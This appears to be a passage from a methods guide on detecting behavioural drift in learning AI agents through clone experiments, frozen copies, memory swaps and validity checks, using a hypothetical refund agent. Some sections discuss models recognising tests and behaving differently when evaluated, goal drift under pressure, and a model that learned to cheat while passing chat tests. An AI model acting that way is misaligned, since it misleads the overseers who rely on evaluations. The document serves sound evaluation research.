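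Studies that fit a growth curve to an agent's own behaviour over weeks of learning are hard to find. The closest designs come from research on users. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion agent that remembered earlier conversations and adapted to corrections. The participants completed 1,093 sessions over 14 days. Because sessions from the same person or the same day are related, the researchers included random effects for each person and for each of their days. They estimated the trend both as a slope per day and as the difference between the first and second weeks, and explored whether the slopes differed between people.

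An evaluator could apply the same structure to test results by replacing people with copies and sessions with repeats. The random effect for each day would account for the day-to-day shifts that make repeats from one afternoon look too consistent. In the published results, participants rated the conversations as more helpful over time. The agent may have learned, but the participants may also have become better at using it or started to judge it differently, so these ratings do not measure drift in the agent.

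## How can copies of an agent show what caused a change?

A growth curve can show that an agent refuses fewer claims each week, but not whether angry customers, a new judge or a new model version caused the decline. To test one of these explanations, an evaluator needs to know how the same agent would have behaved without the suspected cause. The evaluator can save the agent's complete state, start several copies from it and give only some of them the experience being tested. The copies begin with the same notes, model and settings, so any later difference between the two sets must come from the experience or from chance. Medical researchers can't copy a patient, so they randomly assign many patients to groups and compare the averages.

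### A learning copy and a frozen copy

The basic control is a frozen copy, which keeps the agent's state at release and learns nothing afterwards. The evaluator tests it on the same dates as the learning agent and subtracts its change:

effect of learning = (learning agent later − at release) − (frozen copy later − at release)

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the frozen copy's change from the support agent's change. Suppose the support agent's refund rate rises from 10% to 14%, while the frozen copy's rises from 10% to 11% because a new judge counts store credit as a refund. The estimate is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points, assuming the new judge added one point to both agents' rates. That assumption would be wrong if the support agent had begun to offer store credit more often.

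With exact copies, the evaluator can skip half of this calculation and compare only the later scores. Both copies have the same true score at release, so measuring it separately for each only adds noise. If every score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between the two later scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 4 points for the full formula. A test at release is still useful for checking that the copying worked.

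In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) used this design to study group discussion. Groups of 25 agents with assigned roles and opinions argued about a contested topic for ten rounds. The researchers also ran the same agents alone, with each agent rereading only its own earlier replies. Both runs used the same first-round replies, so they started with the same spread of opinion. The groups ended with less varied opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the solo agents' opinions also lost 44% of their variance on average, and without the solo runs the researchers would have attributed that loss to the discussion too.

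A frozen copy stops learning, but its behaviour can still change if the supplier replaces the model it runs on. These invented refund rates show four combinations of model and notes:

| | Notes at release | Current notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 11% |
| New model | 11% | 14% |

The learning agent rose from 10% to 14% and the frozen copy from 10% to 11%, so the formula attributes 3 points to learning. But with the old model, the current notes add only 1 point. The other 2 points appear only when the new model reads those notes, so they are due as much to the model update as to learning. An evaluator can find this out only by testing both models with both the frozen and the current notes while the supplier still offers the old model.

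Giving a model another model's history can have a large effect on its performance. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1 on a web-shopping task with its own history, but only 28.7 with the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The smaller model scored 12.9. Giving the larger model a summary of the inherited history raised its score only to 37.0.

The control should differ from the learning agent only in what the agent has learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving both the same model, task, computing budget, and allowances for context and retrieval. Shao and colleagues' coding agent did not meet this standard, because its instructions changed along with its memories.

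The copies' surroundings also have to match. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, saves what an agent has retained from a period of experience and then puts the agent in a reset world, so tools and materials from the earlier period cannot explain a better score. For the support agent, each copy would get a test shop with the same stock and order records.

### Identical agents, with and without conversation

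*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (November 2026), by Yandan Zheng, Haoran Luo and Anh Tuan Luu, tests whether a conversation changes an agent's answers to unrelated questions. In each run, eight copies of the model Qwen3-122B formed a committee that had to divide a budget. The budget was a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to prepare a company's workforce for AI in the Riverton scenario.

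In the main condition, the agents were identical except for a private brief. In the Greenfield committee, for example, half the agents saw data favouring education, and the other half saw data favouring green spaces and mental health. The agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always within their own half.

Each agent answered a ten-item questionnaire measuring five personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after the conversations. The researchers defined an agent's drift as the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores. One Riverton agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5, so its drift was 1.5. Its twin had the same brief but no conversations, and its scores did not change.

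The table shows the average drift in five conditions.

| Private briefs | Between the two tests | Runs per scenario | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Yes | 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Yes | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No | 30 rounds of conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| No | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

(In a sixth condition, all the agents had the same brief and could talk to anyone. It changed two things at once, so the researchers drew no conclusions from it about causes.)

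The main comparison is between the first and third rows, which have the same briefs and differ only in conversation. Conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait. Zheng and colleagues checked these differences by reshuffling whole runs between the two conditions. Thirteen runs can be divided into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways, and in Greenfield no other division gave a difference as large as the real one. If conversation had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one would be 1/1,287, or 0.0008, in Greenfield and 0.0039 in Riverton.

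### Why agents that did nothing also drifted

The agents in the last row had no brief and no conversation, yet they "drifted" by an average of 1.19 points in Greenfield and 0.98 in Riverton. These averages are calculated from the reported contrasts. Agents with both a brief and conversation drifted by 1.680 in Greenfield, which was 0.492 more than agents with neither, and by 1.625 in Riverton, which was 0.646 more.

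These agents had not changed, but they answered at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers varied. Only one of the 24 agents in Greenfield and five of the 24 in Riverton got the same scores on both tests. Each trait score averages two answers, so changing one answer by one point adds half a point of drift. Two or three such changes are enough to reach 1.19, because rises and falls add up in an unsigned measure instead of cancelling.

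The noise floor also seems to depend on the condition. Agents given only a brief drifted less than agents given nothing, perhaps because the brief made their answers more predictable, although with so few runs the difference could be chance. If the researchers had used the agents without briefs as their control, the estimated effects would have been 0.49 and 0.65, and the Greenfield estimate would have been little more than half as large.

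If a brief can make answers steadier, conversation might make them less steady, which would increase drift even if the agents' average answers stayed the same. But the scores moved in consistent directions, which counts against this as the whole explanation. In all eight Greenfield runs with conversation, extraversion and neuroticism rose relative to the control, by 0.30 and 0.36 on average. In Riverton, agreeableness fell in all eight runs and openness in seven.

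The researchers also retested the saved states at temperature zero. The agents with briefs but no conversation then gave identical scores before and after, so their drift was zero, while conversation produced a drift of 1.23 in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton. These effects are larger than the original ones, which fits the earlier calculation that subtracting one unsigned distance from another understates a real change. However, temperature zero can also exaggerate a small shift.

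### How much of the effect is social

Thirty rounds of conversation also give an agent a long history of its own writing. To separate the effect of this history from the influence of other agents, Zheng and colleagues had some agents spend the 30 rounds alone, reasoning about the budget, reconsidering their view and writing it down. These agents made the same number of calls to the model as the agents in conversation.

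Writing alone raised drift by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The extra drift with conversation, 0.230 and 0.200, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a long history changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, but only weak evidence that talking to others adds to this. The solo agents in Fadel and colleagues' study also changed a great deal.

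The size of the effect varies between models. In a follow-up that compared eight runs with conversation to five without, drift rose by 1.65 and 1.29 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.11 and 0.003 in GPT-4.1-mini. GLM-4.7-Flash drifted by about 4.15 even without conversation. Completely random answers would give 5.67, so we can learn almost nothing from this model about the effect of conversation.

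In an earlier comparison using DeepSeek-V3, the recorded model identifiers differed between the runs with and without conversation, so the two sets of agents may not have been copies of the same model.

All the agents took the second test immediately after the 30 rounds, so the study does not show whether the change lasts. The next section discusses whether a change of 0.18 points per trait would affect an agent's work.

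### Why 64 agents may count as 14

In each scenario, the main condition had eight runs of eight agents, or 64 agents. Zheng and colleagues treated these as eight pieces of evidence, one per run, because agents that talk to each other share a history. A persuasive argument from one agent in the second round may change several others by the thirtieth, and their similar scores would then reflect one event.

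The usual correction is the design effect. If *m* agents share each history and their scores have a correlation of ρ within it, the variance of the average is larger than for independent agents by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With eight agents per history and a correlation of 0.5 between agents that share a history, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 64 agents provide as much information as 64/4.5 ≈ 14 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would provide only as much as eight independent agents, one for each history.

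Adding more agents to the same history soon adds little precision. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 50 agents in one history give about as much precision as 8.5 independent agents, and a thousand give as much as 9.9. The limit is 1/ρ, or ten here. Running more histories is therefore a better way to gain precision.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Zheng and colleagues measured much lower values, from −0.08 to 0.13. The highest came from Greenfield agents that had a brief but no conversation, and the agents that did talk had correlations of −0.08 and 0.03. With five to eight runs per condition, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so none clearly differs from zero. Despite the study's title, these figures do not show that conversation made agents' amounts of drift more alike. But they are too imprecise to rule out a correlation that would matter, especially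 in larger groups, so counting runs is safer.

Interaction also limits which agents can serve as controls. If the shop lets one copy talk to angry customers and then exchange notes with a second copy, the second copy no longer shows what would have happened without those customers. The shop has to assign each copy's whole history to one condition and prevent copies in different conditions from interacting.

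The 108 comparisons in Fadel and colleagues' study also overlap because each solo run was compared with three groups, each with a different communication network. An unusual solo run would therefore affect three comparisons.

### One world, run ten times

Repeating a whole history shows which results are predictable and which are accidents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Tom Alisch and colleagues ran the same simulated world ten times. Its 50 agents had different personas and no assigned goals, wrote their own memories, and could contact each other on three social media platforms. Each run began with the same agents and empty memories, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the agents' answers and the timing of their turns.

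The researchers saved every agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings at eleven points during the first 65 hours. They tested copies of the agents outside the running world, so the test questions could not influence later events.

In every run, the agents contacted many others at first, then settled into regular contact with a few. Of 37 measures of networks and behaviour, 32 met the researchers' standard for stability, but the standard was generous, since a measure passed if its standard deviation across runs was less than 71% of its average.

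Which pairs of agents formed lasting connections was much less predictable. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 agents, 544 formed a lasting connection in at least one run, but only 56 did so in three or more. Still, 23 pairs connected in at least four runs, compared with about 12 when the researchers shuffled partners while keeping each agent's number of connections the same. This excess did not appear in ten further runs with the model Llama 4 Scout.

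Watching one run would not have shown which friendships would recur. The same problem affects any story about a single agent, such as the service agent that started granting refunds after one high rating. The shop could send ten copies of its agent through the same three months. If nine write a note in favour of refunds, the experience reliably produces the note, but if only one does, chance played a large part. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times for similar reasons, and treats the variation between runs as a result to report rather than average away.

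### Swapping memories

Copies can also show which part of an agent's state carries a change. In the memory swaps mentioned earlier, Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memory of one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona with that of each of 20 ordinary agents in turn, leaving the personas in place. Each resulting copy completed 40 tasks, which produced 105 measures of behaviour. The researchers summarised these as a distance from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

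| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 0.71. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory closed the gap by 0.41, which the researchers report as about 60%. Giving it the authoritarian persona instead closed slightly more than half the gap. These shares add up to about 112%, rather than the 100% expected if memory and persona worked separately, so their effects seem to overlap. That would make sense, because the authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memory.

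Distance from the centre does not show direction, so an agent could move 60% as far as the donor without moving towards it. When the researchers plotted the two main dimensions of the scores, the swapped agents lay between the two types, which supports their interpretation. Any mismatch between persona and memory might push an agent away from the average, so a useful check would be to swap memories between pairs of ordinary agents and give them the same tasks.

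The memory moved agents slightly further than the persona did in 15 of the 20 pairs, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.02). But the donor in all 20 pairs was the same authoritarian agent. The result therefore holds for different recipients, but another donor's memory might not have the same effect.

The researchers also made swaps inside a running world, this time exchanging conversation histories as well as memories. One ordinary agent took 49 actions on the platforms in a 24-hour control run, but none after receiving the state of the authoritarian agent, which had fallen silent by then. Another agent addressed 53 messages to particular agents in its control run and 1,148 after receiving the state of a very active agent called Leonard. Mary, Leonard's regular partner, stopped writing to his old account and began writing to the one that now had his memories. These results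 come from a few agents in one world, but they show that a transferred history can affect actions as well as answers to a test.

The shop can use the same method to test whether its agent's notes caused the rise in refunds. It would give the current notes to a copy of the release state, and the notes from release to a copy of the current state. If they did, the first copy should grant refunds about 14% of the time and the second about 10%.

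Such a swap cannot show which note caused the change. *ReplayLens* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps choosing option A after reading records of earlier trials. The agent may have added up the scores, or it may prefer the name "A" or whichever option is listed first. All three rules lead to the same choice with the original records, so switching the memory on and off cannot distinguish them, but changing the names or the order in a copy of the records can. The shop could likewise remove one note at a time, or keep the note and change the reason written in it.

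### Undoing the suspected cause

In a reversal test, the evaluator removes the suspected cause and checks whether the old behaviour returns. If it does, the cause was still sustaining the change. If not, the evaluator may have suspected the wrong cause, or the original cause may have left other traces, such as notes the agent wrote in the meantime.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that stopped answering as Paul and referred to Paul as someone else after a series of automated status checks. The old behaviour returned in all 46 tests with similar checks, including an exact replay of the incident, as long as the description of Paul stayed in the agent's instructions. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the repeated messages had displaced the persona.

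The agent's software sent that description only on the first turn of each session. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and a single status check was enough to cause a failure. None of the 20 sessions that received the description on every turn failed. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions tested and in all five tests within one continuing conversation. These tests showed that an explanation based only on the logs would have been wrong.

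The conversation history still mattered. Even without the description, none of 20 sessions failed after a substantial exchange with a person. Some recoveries were superficial. In 18 sessions where a user's correction seemed to have fixed the problem, only one agent identified itself as Paul when asked, compared with all 17 in the control group.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found that restoring an agent's original self-description only partly reversed a change in its behaviour. The original description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one telling the agent to be concise and decisive, let the agent build up memories from conversations, then restored the original description but kept the memories. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the decisive style.

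| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The edit raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the reversal, or (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 68%.

That figure is very uncertain. It comes from five tasks, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment, and from one family of models, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers and GPT-4.1 judging them. The share would have been 48% if the judge had scored the restored agent's answers one point lower on each task, and 88% if it had scored them one point higher. The judge also saw the agent's current self-description alongside each answer, which may have influenced its scores. The edited agent's scores had reached the top of the scale, so the true effect of the edit may have been larger and the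 share that remained smaller.

A more serious problem is that the user in the conversations repeatedly asked for fast, decisive answers with few caveats, and told the agent to remember that the team valued speed. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored the same requests and become just as decisive. Tallam did not test this, so the experiment shows that memories can outweigh a self-description, but not that editing the description had a lasting effect through those memories.

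A later pilot in the same paper used ten tasks, no judge and two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control agent's answer to the same task. After the reversal, an average of 78% of that distance remained for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The memories in the pilot were 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, all unrelated to decisiveness. The restored agent therefore received its original description plus 50 irrelevant items, and nothing in its input depended on the edit. The distance to the control answer probably reflects the extra text and ordinary random variation. The pilot also compared each control answer with itself, which always gives a distance of zero. Comparing it with a second control answer would have shown how much answers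 vary by chance. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot distinguish a trace left in memory from a general response to changed context.

Tallam planned a factorial experiment to separate them, testing combinations of conditions on three models for a total of 2,700 answers. It adds one condition that restores the description and clears the memory. Another replaces the memory with neutral text of the same length, which should show whether the content of the memories matters and not just their length. The May 2026 version of the paper contains the plan but no results. If the memories are again written in advance, the experiment still cannot show whether an agent's own memories preserve the effect of an edit.

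A direct test would run two sets of copies through the same conversations, one with the careful description and one with the decisive description, and let each copy write its own memories. Every copy would then receive the careful description. If the copies that started with the decisive description were still more decisive than the others, the edit must have affected what they stored. *Experience Rot* (2026), which found that agents with stored experience stop checking their work, also recommends using agents' own records, because handwritten histories can contain procedures that influence the result.

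An agent that learns by changing its weights has no separate note to delete, but an evaluator who has saved the earlier weights can restore them and repeat the agent's experiences without the suspected cause. For the support agent, the evaluator could replay the three months to several copies with the angry customers and to several without them, then compare how many in each group become more generous.

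## Do test scores show how the agent behaves outside the test?

The 200 written complaints are only a stand-in for those of the shop's real customers. If the support agent grants refunds for 14% of them instead of 10%, the shop may conclude that the agent also grants more refunds in its daily work, or even that it now cares more about pleasing customers than about the shop's money. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. Psychologists call this validity, which Lin describes as an argument for a particular interpretation of a test's scores rather than a property of the test itself, so the same test can be good at predicting refunds even if it is useless as a measure of values.

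### Questionnaire answers and behaviour in tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues compared models' answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in ordinary tasks. They tested for sexism by having each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and counting stereotyped words. They tested for racism by asking where to live in ten American cities and comparing the suggestions for white and Black users. For morality, they asked for advice on 227 dilemmas and checked which values the advice favoured.

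The questionnaires were moderately reliable. Most of the 17 models answered reworded items about as consistently as a group of 144 people, although many changed their answers when the options came in reverse order. The scores also correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47).

But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the matching tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Models with low racism scores tended to favour white users more in their housing advice. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" can trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not.

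The tasks also have problems. The published list of "communal" words for the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about Kelly counts as more stereotyped than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph. The housing task depends partly on knowledge, because a model that doesn't know which neighbourhoods are rich cannot steer users towards them. This may partly explain why the gap between white and Black users grew from 0.86 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 in the largest. Only 16 models completed the tasks, so a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study is good evidence that evaluators should not treat a questionnaire score as a measure of conduct without checking, but weaker evidence that the two are negatively correlated.

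It also compares different models, while a study of drift compares one agent at different times. Suppose the support agent sounds stricter in a questionnaire than it is with customers. If that gap stays constant, it cancels out when the shop subtracts the score at release from later scores. If the gap grows as the agent learns, its questionnaire answers could stay the same while its payouts rise.

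### One model, two settings

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared different kinds of behaviour in one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, after training it on medical advice. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in known steps from none to all. One test measured whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task did not require, and another used new medical questions. Kaplan tested the model both with and without written reasoning before its answers.

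| Harmful share of the training advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in declining extra power, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Change in declining extra power, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |

The changes are relative to the same model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the two measures moved together, so the test about power reflected a wider change. With reasoning on, both changes were much smaller. A shop that tests its agent with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money could therefore miss a large change. Kaplan produced the drift deliberately by training the weights, so the study does not show how often an agent's own experience would cause similar drift.

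### Traits measured from records of work

Researchers can also infer traits from what agents do, without asking any questions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 recorded runs and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. A language model labelled each step with actions such as planning or analysing, and a dictionary program counted kinds of words. This gave 318 features. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, the researchers kept a feature only if it met three conditions:

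- It gave similar averages in random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task.
- It ranked models similarly across tasks.
- It varied enough between models to tell them apart.

Only 79 features passed. A factor analysis reduced them to six traits, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

These traits correlated only weakly with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The correlation between the energetic trait and self-reported extraversion was 0.07, compared with about 0.30 for matched traits and behaviour in people. The reported p-value implies a sample of about 65 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.31. Some of the pairings between traits and questionnaire scales are also loose. The "responsible" trait, which the researchers paired with agreeableness, mostly reflects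 words such as "we", "you" and "please".

Still, given these results, a shift of about 0.18 points per trait in the questionnaire scores of the previous section's committee agents is poor evidence that they would work differently after conversation. A direct check would compare the budgets that copies of the agents propose with and without the conversations.

The shop could apply Zhao and colleagues' approach to its own logs, for example by tracking how often the agent checks a parcel's location before granting a refund. But it should choose its features differently, because the study's filters remove any habit that all models share, and such a habit could still change as one agent learns. The recorded runs also came from 21 public benchmarks. These were not designed to measure personality, but they are still tests, so the runs don't show how agents behave with customers.

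### Choices that have a cost

Arike and colleagues measured an agent's goal by where it invested its money, because models' accounts of their own goals can be unreliable. Money invested in low-emission shares could not go into more profitable ones, so the agent had to trade one goal against the other. The agents drifted away from profit, as described earlier. When the prompt simply told them to cut emissions, they also drifted away from that goal, but by less (0.25 to 0.37). They moved towards whichever goal the news articles and emails favoured. This is better evidence that they gave in to pressure than that they had acquired a new value, although the larger drift away from profit may reflect some preference for lower emissions.

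In *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models continued from the history of a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted for 30 steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. GPT-5-mini struggled until the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held, so its earlier failures probably came from an unclear instruction rather than a different goal.

A shorter test did not predict which models would drift. In that test, each agent received one goal in its main instructions and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen3-235B followed the main instructions more often than most models, but it picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user in the short test, yet it resisted drift better in several longer tests.

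Stored memories can change actions too. Dabas and colleagues showed that remembered personal preferences affected how agents did unrelated professional tasks. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems, partly because these often saved a preference without its context. A note that a user likes cheap holidays could become a general instruction to choose the cheapest option. Memories had more influence when they shared key words with the task, but replacing them with memories that shared none still left 85% of the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The agents acted differently because they misapplied a user's preference, which is not the same as having new values of their own.

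### When a change in behaviour is a change in values

Suppose three copies of the support agent each go from granting 10% of refund requests to granting 14%. One has learned that the courier's tracking data are unreliable. Another has learned that refunds close cases faster. The third now gives more weight to customers' satisfaction than to the shop's money. Only the third has changed its values, in the practical sense of lasting priorities that affect many kinds of choices.

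We can't tell these copies apart by their refund rate, but we can by changing their circumstances. If the shop shows that the tracking data are now accurate, the copy that distrusted them should become stricter again. If refunds no longer close cases faster, the copy that wanted quick results should also become stricter. The third copy should stay generous in both situations.

A change in values should also appear across different tasks. The third copy might offer larger discounts, spend longer on difficult customers and give more generous advice about subscriptions. The tasks should differ in format as well as subject. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

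The evaluator should then test whether the agent still acts on the supposed value when doing so has drawbacks for the agent. An agent can agree with a statement about kindness to customers without giving anything up. If it keeps granting refunds when this means more work or worse ratings, that is stronger evidence that it gives customers priority. The investment choices in Arike and colleagues' study involve a real trade-off of this kind, but an agent told to pursue a goal may be following instructions, so the evaluator also has to vary the instructions.

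Finally, a change in disposition has to last beyond one conversation. An agent may become more lenient with an angry customer and return to normal in the next conversation. The shop can check for this by testing the agent again in a new session, with its notes still in place. If the shift remains, a further test without the notes will show whether it depends on them, but it counts as lasting either way.

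Even all this evidence would not show whether a language model has values in the way a person does. Arike and colleagues avoid that question by describing only behaviour, and the shop can do the same. It can report that its agent consistently favours customers across several tasks, even when that means giving something up, without claiming anything about what the agent feels or wants.

### Low drift in simulated societies

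In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) looked directly for changes in agents' values and found few. They created about 1,200 simulated people based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They assigned each agent a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to self-expression. The agents debated in pairs on topics such as water limits for farmers. Each had six conversations on average and carried a summary of every conversation into the next. A judge model rated the values the agents expressed.

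| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The table uses the stricter of two scoring rules. Under the lenient rule, which also accepts a balanced position as a match, drift was only 0.8% to 2.4%.

The rates are low partly because Atif and colleagues measured drift from each agent's first two conversations, not from its assigned values. An agent that abandoned its assigned values immediately and never returned to them counts as stable. With Gemma, 10.3% of agents were assigned traditional, survival-oriented values, but 39.2% expressed them in the final assessment. If at most 6.4% of agents drifted after the first two conversations, most of this difference must already have been present by the end of those conversations. The agents may have failed to play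 their assigned roles from the start, or they may have changed rapidly during those conversations, which this definition of drift would miss.

The study also compares the first two conversations with the agent's complete history, which includes those two. With six conversations, a third of the history is in both samples, so the comparison may miss a change near the end. Judge errors could instead make change look more common than it is, since different verdicts on a few percent of unchanged agents could be enough to produce rates like these. Because the agents only debated, the results do not show whether they would have acted on the values they expressed.

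### How testing affects an agent that learns

If the shop sends its 200 complaints to the live agent, the agent may save notes about them. When the shop sends the same complaints again a month later, the agent could look up its earlier decisions and repeat them, which would make it seem more consistent than it is with new customers. If staff also correct its answers, it may learn what they want on those complaints. An agent that updates its weights could train on the test conversations. Lin warns of a similar problem with published questionnaires, whose items may be in the models' training data.

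To measure how testing affects the agent, the shop could run twenty copies of it through the same simulated three months, testing ten every week and the other ten only at the end. If the two groups' final test results differed by more than chance would produce, the difference would be due to the earlier tests.

An agent may also recognise a test it has never seen. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use, mostly public chats and coding sessions. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three companies tested scored higher than its predecessors.

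Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly and chose the questions that worked best for each one. This assumes the models answered honestly. The scores also depend on the transcripts. Differences in which model wrote the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, so a shop could get a different result with its own logs.

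Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered internal signals linked to test recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed, but Kaplan cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In Kaplan's own experiment, the model drifted as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. But the questions overall averaged 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model would treat real users.

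The main danger in measuring drift is that the agent gets better at recognising tests as it learns. Suppose the support agent recognises none of the test complaints at release and grants 10% of refund requests both in the test and in daily work. Three months later, it grants 18% in daily work. In the test, it now recognises 70% of the complaints and grants 8% of those, but still grants 18% of the rest. Its test score is 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 8 = 11%, so the shop sees a rise of one percentage point instead of eight.

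### Remedies and their limits

A disposable copy with learning switched off still has everything the agent has learned, so it may recognise a test. It also cannot show behaviour that depends on learning during the task, such as writing a note after one complaint and acting on it when handling the next. To test for that, the shop can leave learning on in a disposable copy.

Parallel forms are versions of a test with different wording that should measure the same thing. They help when an agent may remember the original items, but the forms are never perfectly equal. When Jung and colleagues reworded the items in the sexism questionnaire, only 41% to 74% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. If the support agent scores 10% on one form at release and 14% on another three months later, a difference between the forms may explain the increase. The shop can check by also giving the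 new form to a copy of the agent as it was at release.

Entirely fresh items are harder for the agent to remember but add more noise. In the invented generosity ratings used earlier, the variance between complaints was 400, which cancels out only if the complaints stay the same. A new random set of 200 complaints adds 400/200 = 2 to the error variance of each score, raising it from 5.5 to 7.5. The smallest reliable change then grows from 6.5 to 7.6 points. The shop can remove this extra noise by giving the same fresh complaints to both the release state and the current state, if it can still run the release state.

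Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of test recognition because the agent is not being tested. But the cases change over time, as they did for the courier that broke more parcels. Customers may also have heard that the agent is generous and started to ask for more. Rare but serious situations may not appear in the records.

The shop can combine the two approaches by replaying real complaints to copies of the agent in its release state and its current state. Each replay should start with the customer's first message and have a simulated customer answer from there, rather than use a long conversation that includes the agent's old replies. Both copies might pick up the habits in those replies, which would hide a real difference between them. However, an unconvincing simulation could make the exchange recognisable as a test again.

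## How much testing does it take to detect drift or to rule it out?

Every reply in a test costs money, and so does every month of simulated customers that a copy goes through beforehand. A supplier that wants to know how much its support agents have changed on average between two dates can pay for more histories, more test days, more complaints or more repeats. Each of these reduces a different part of the error. The variance of the estimated average change is roughly

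variance = V_history/*H* + V_item/*I* + 2V_day/*D* + 2V_reply/*N*

*H* is the number of histories, *I* the number of different complaints, *D* the number of test days around each date, and *N* the total number of replies collected around each date. V_history measures how much the true change differs between histories, and V_item how much it differs between complaints. V_day measures shifts that affect everything tested on the same day, and V_reply measures random variation between replies to the same complaint. The last two terms are doubled because day shifts and reply variation affect the measurements at both dates.

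In the earlier example of generosity ratings, V_day was 4 and V_reply was 300. If V_history is 25 and V_item is 100, the formula gives these standard errors for the average change:

| Design, with 200 complaints | Replies per date | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one run | 200 | 6.0 |
| One copy, five runs on one day | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| One copy, one run on each of five days | 1,000 | 5.3 |
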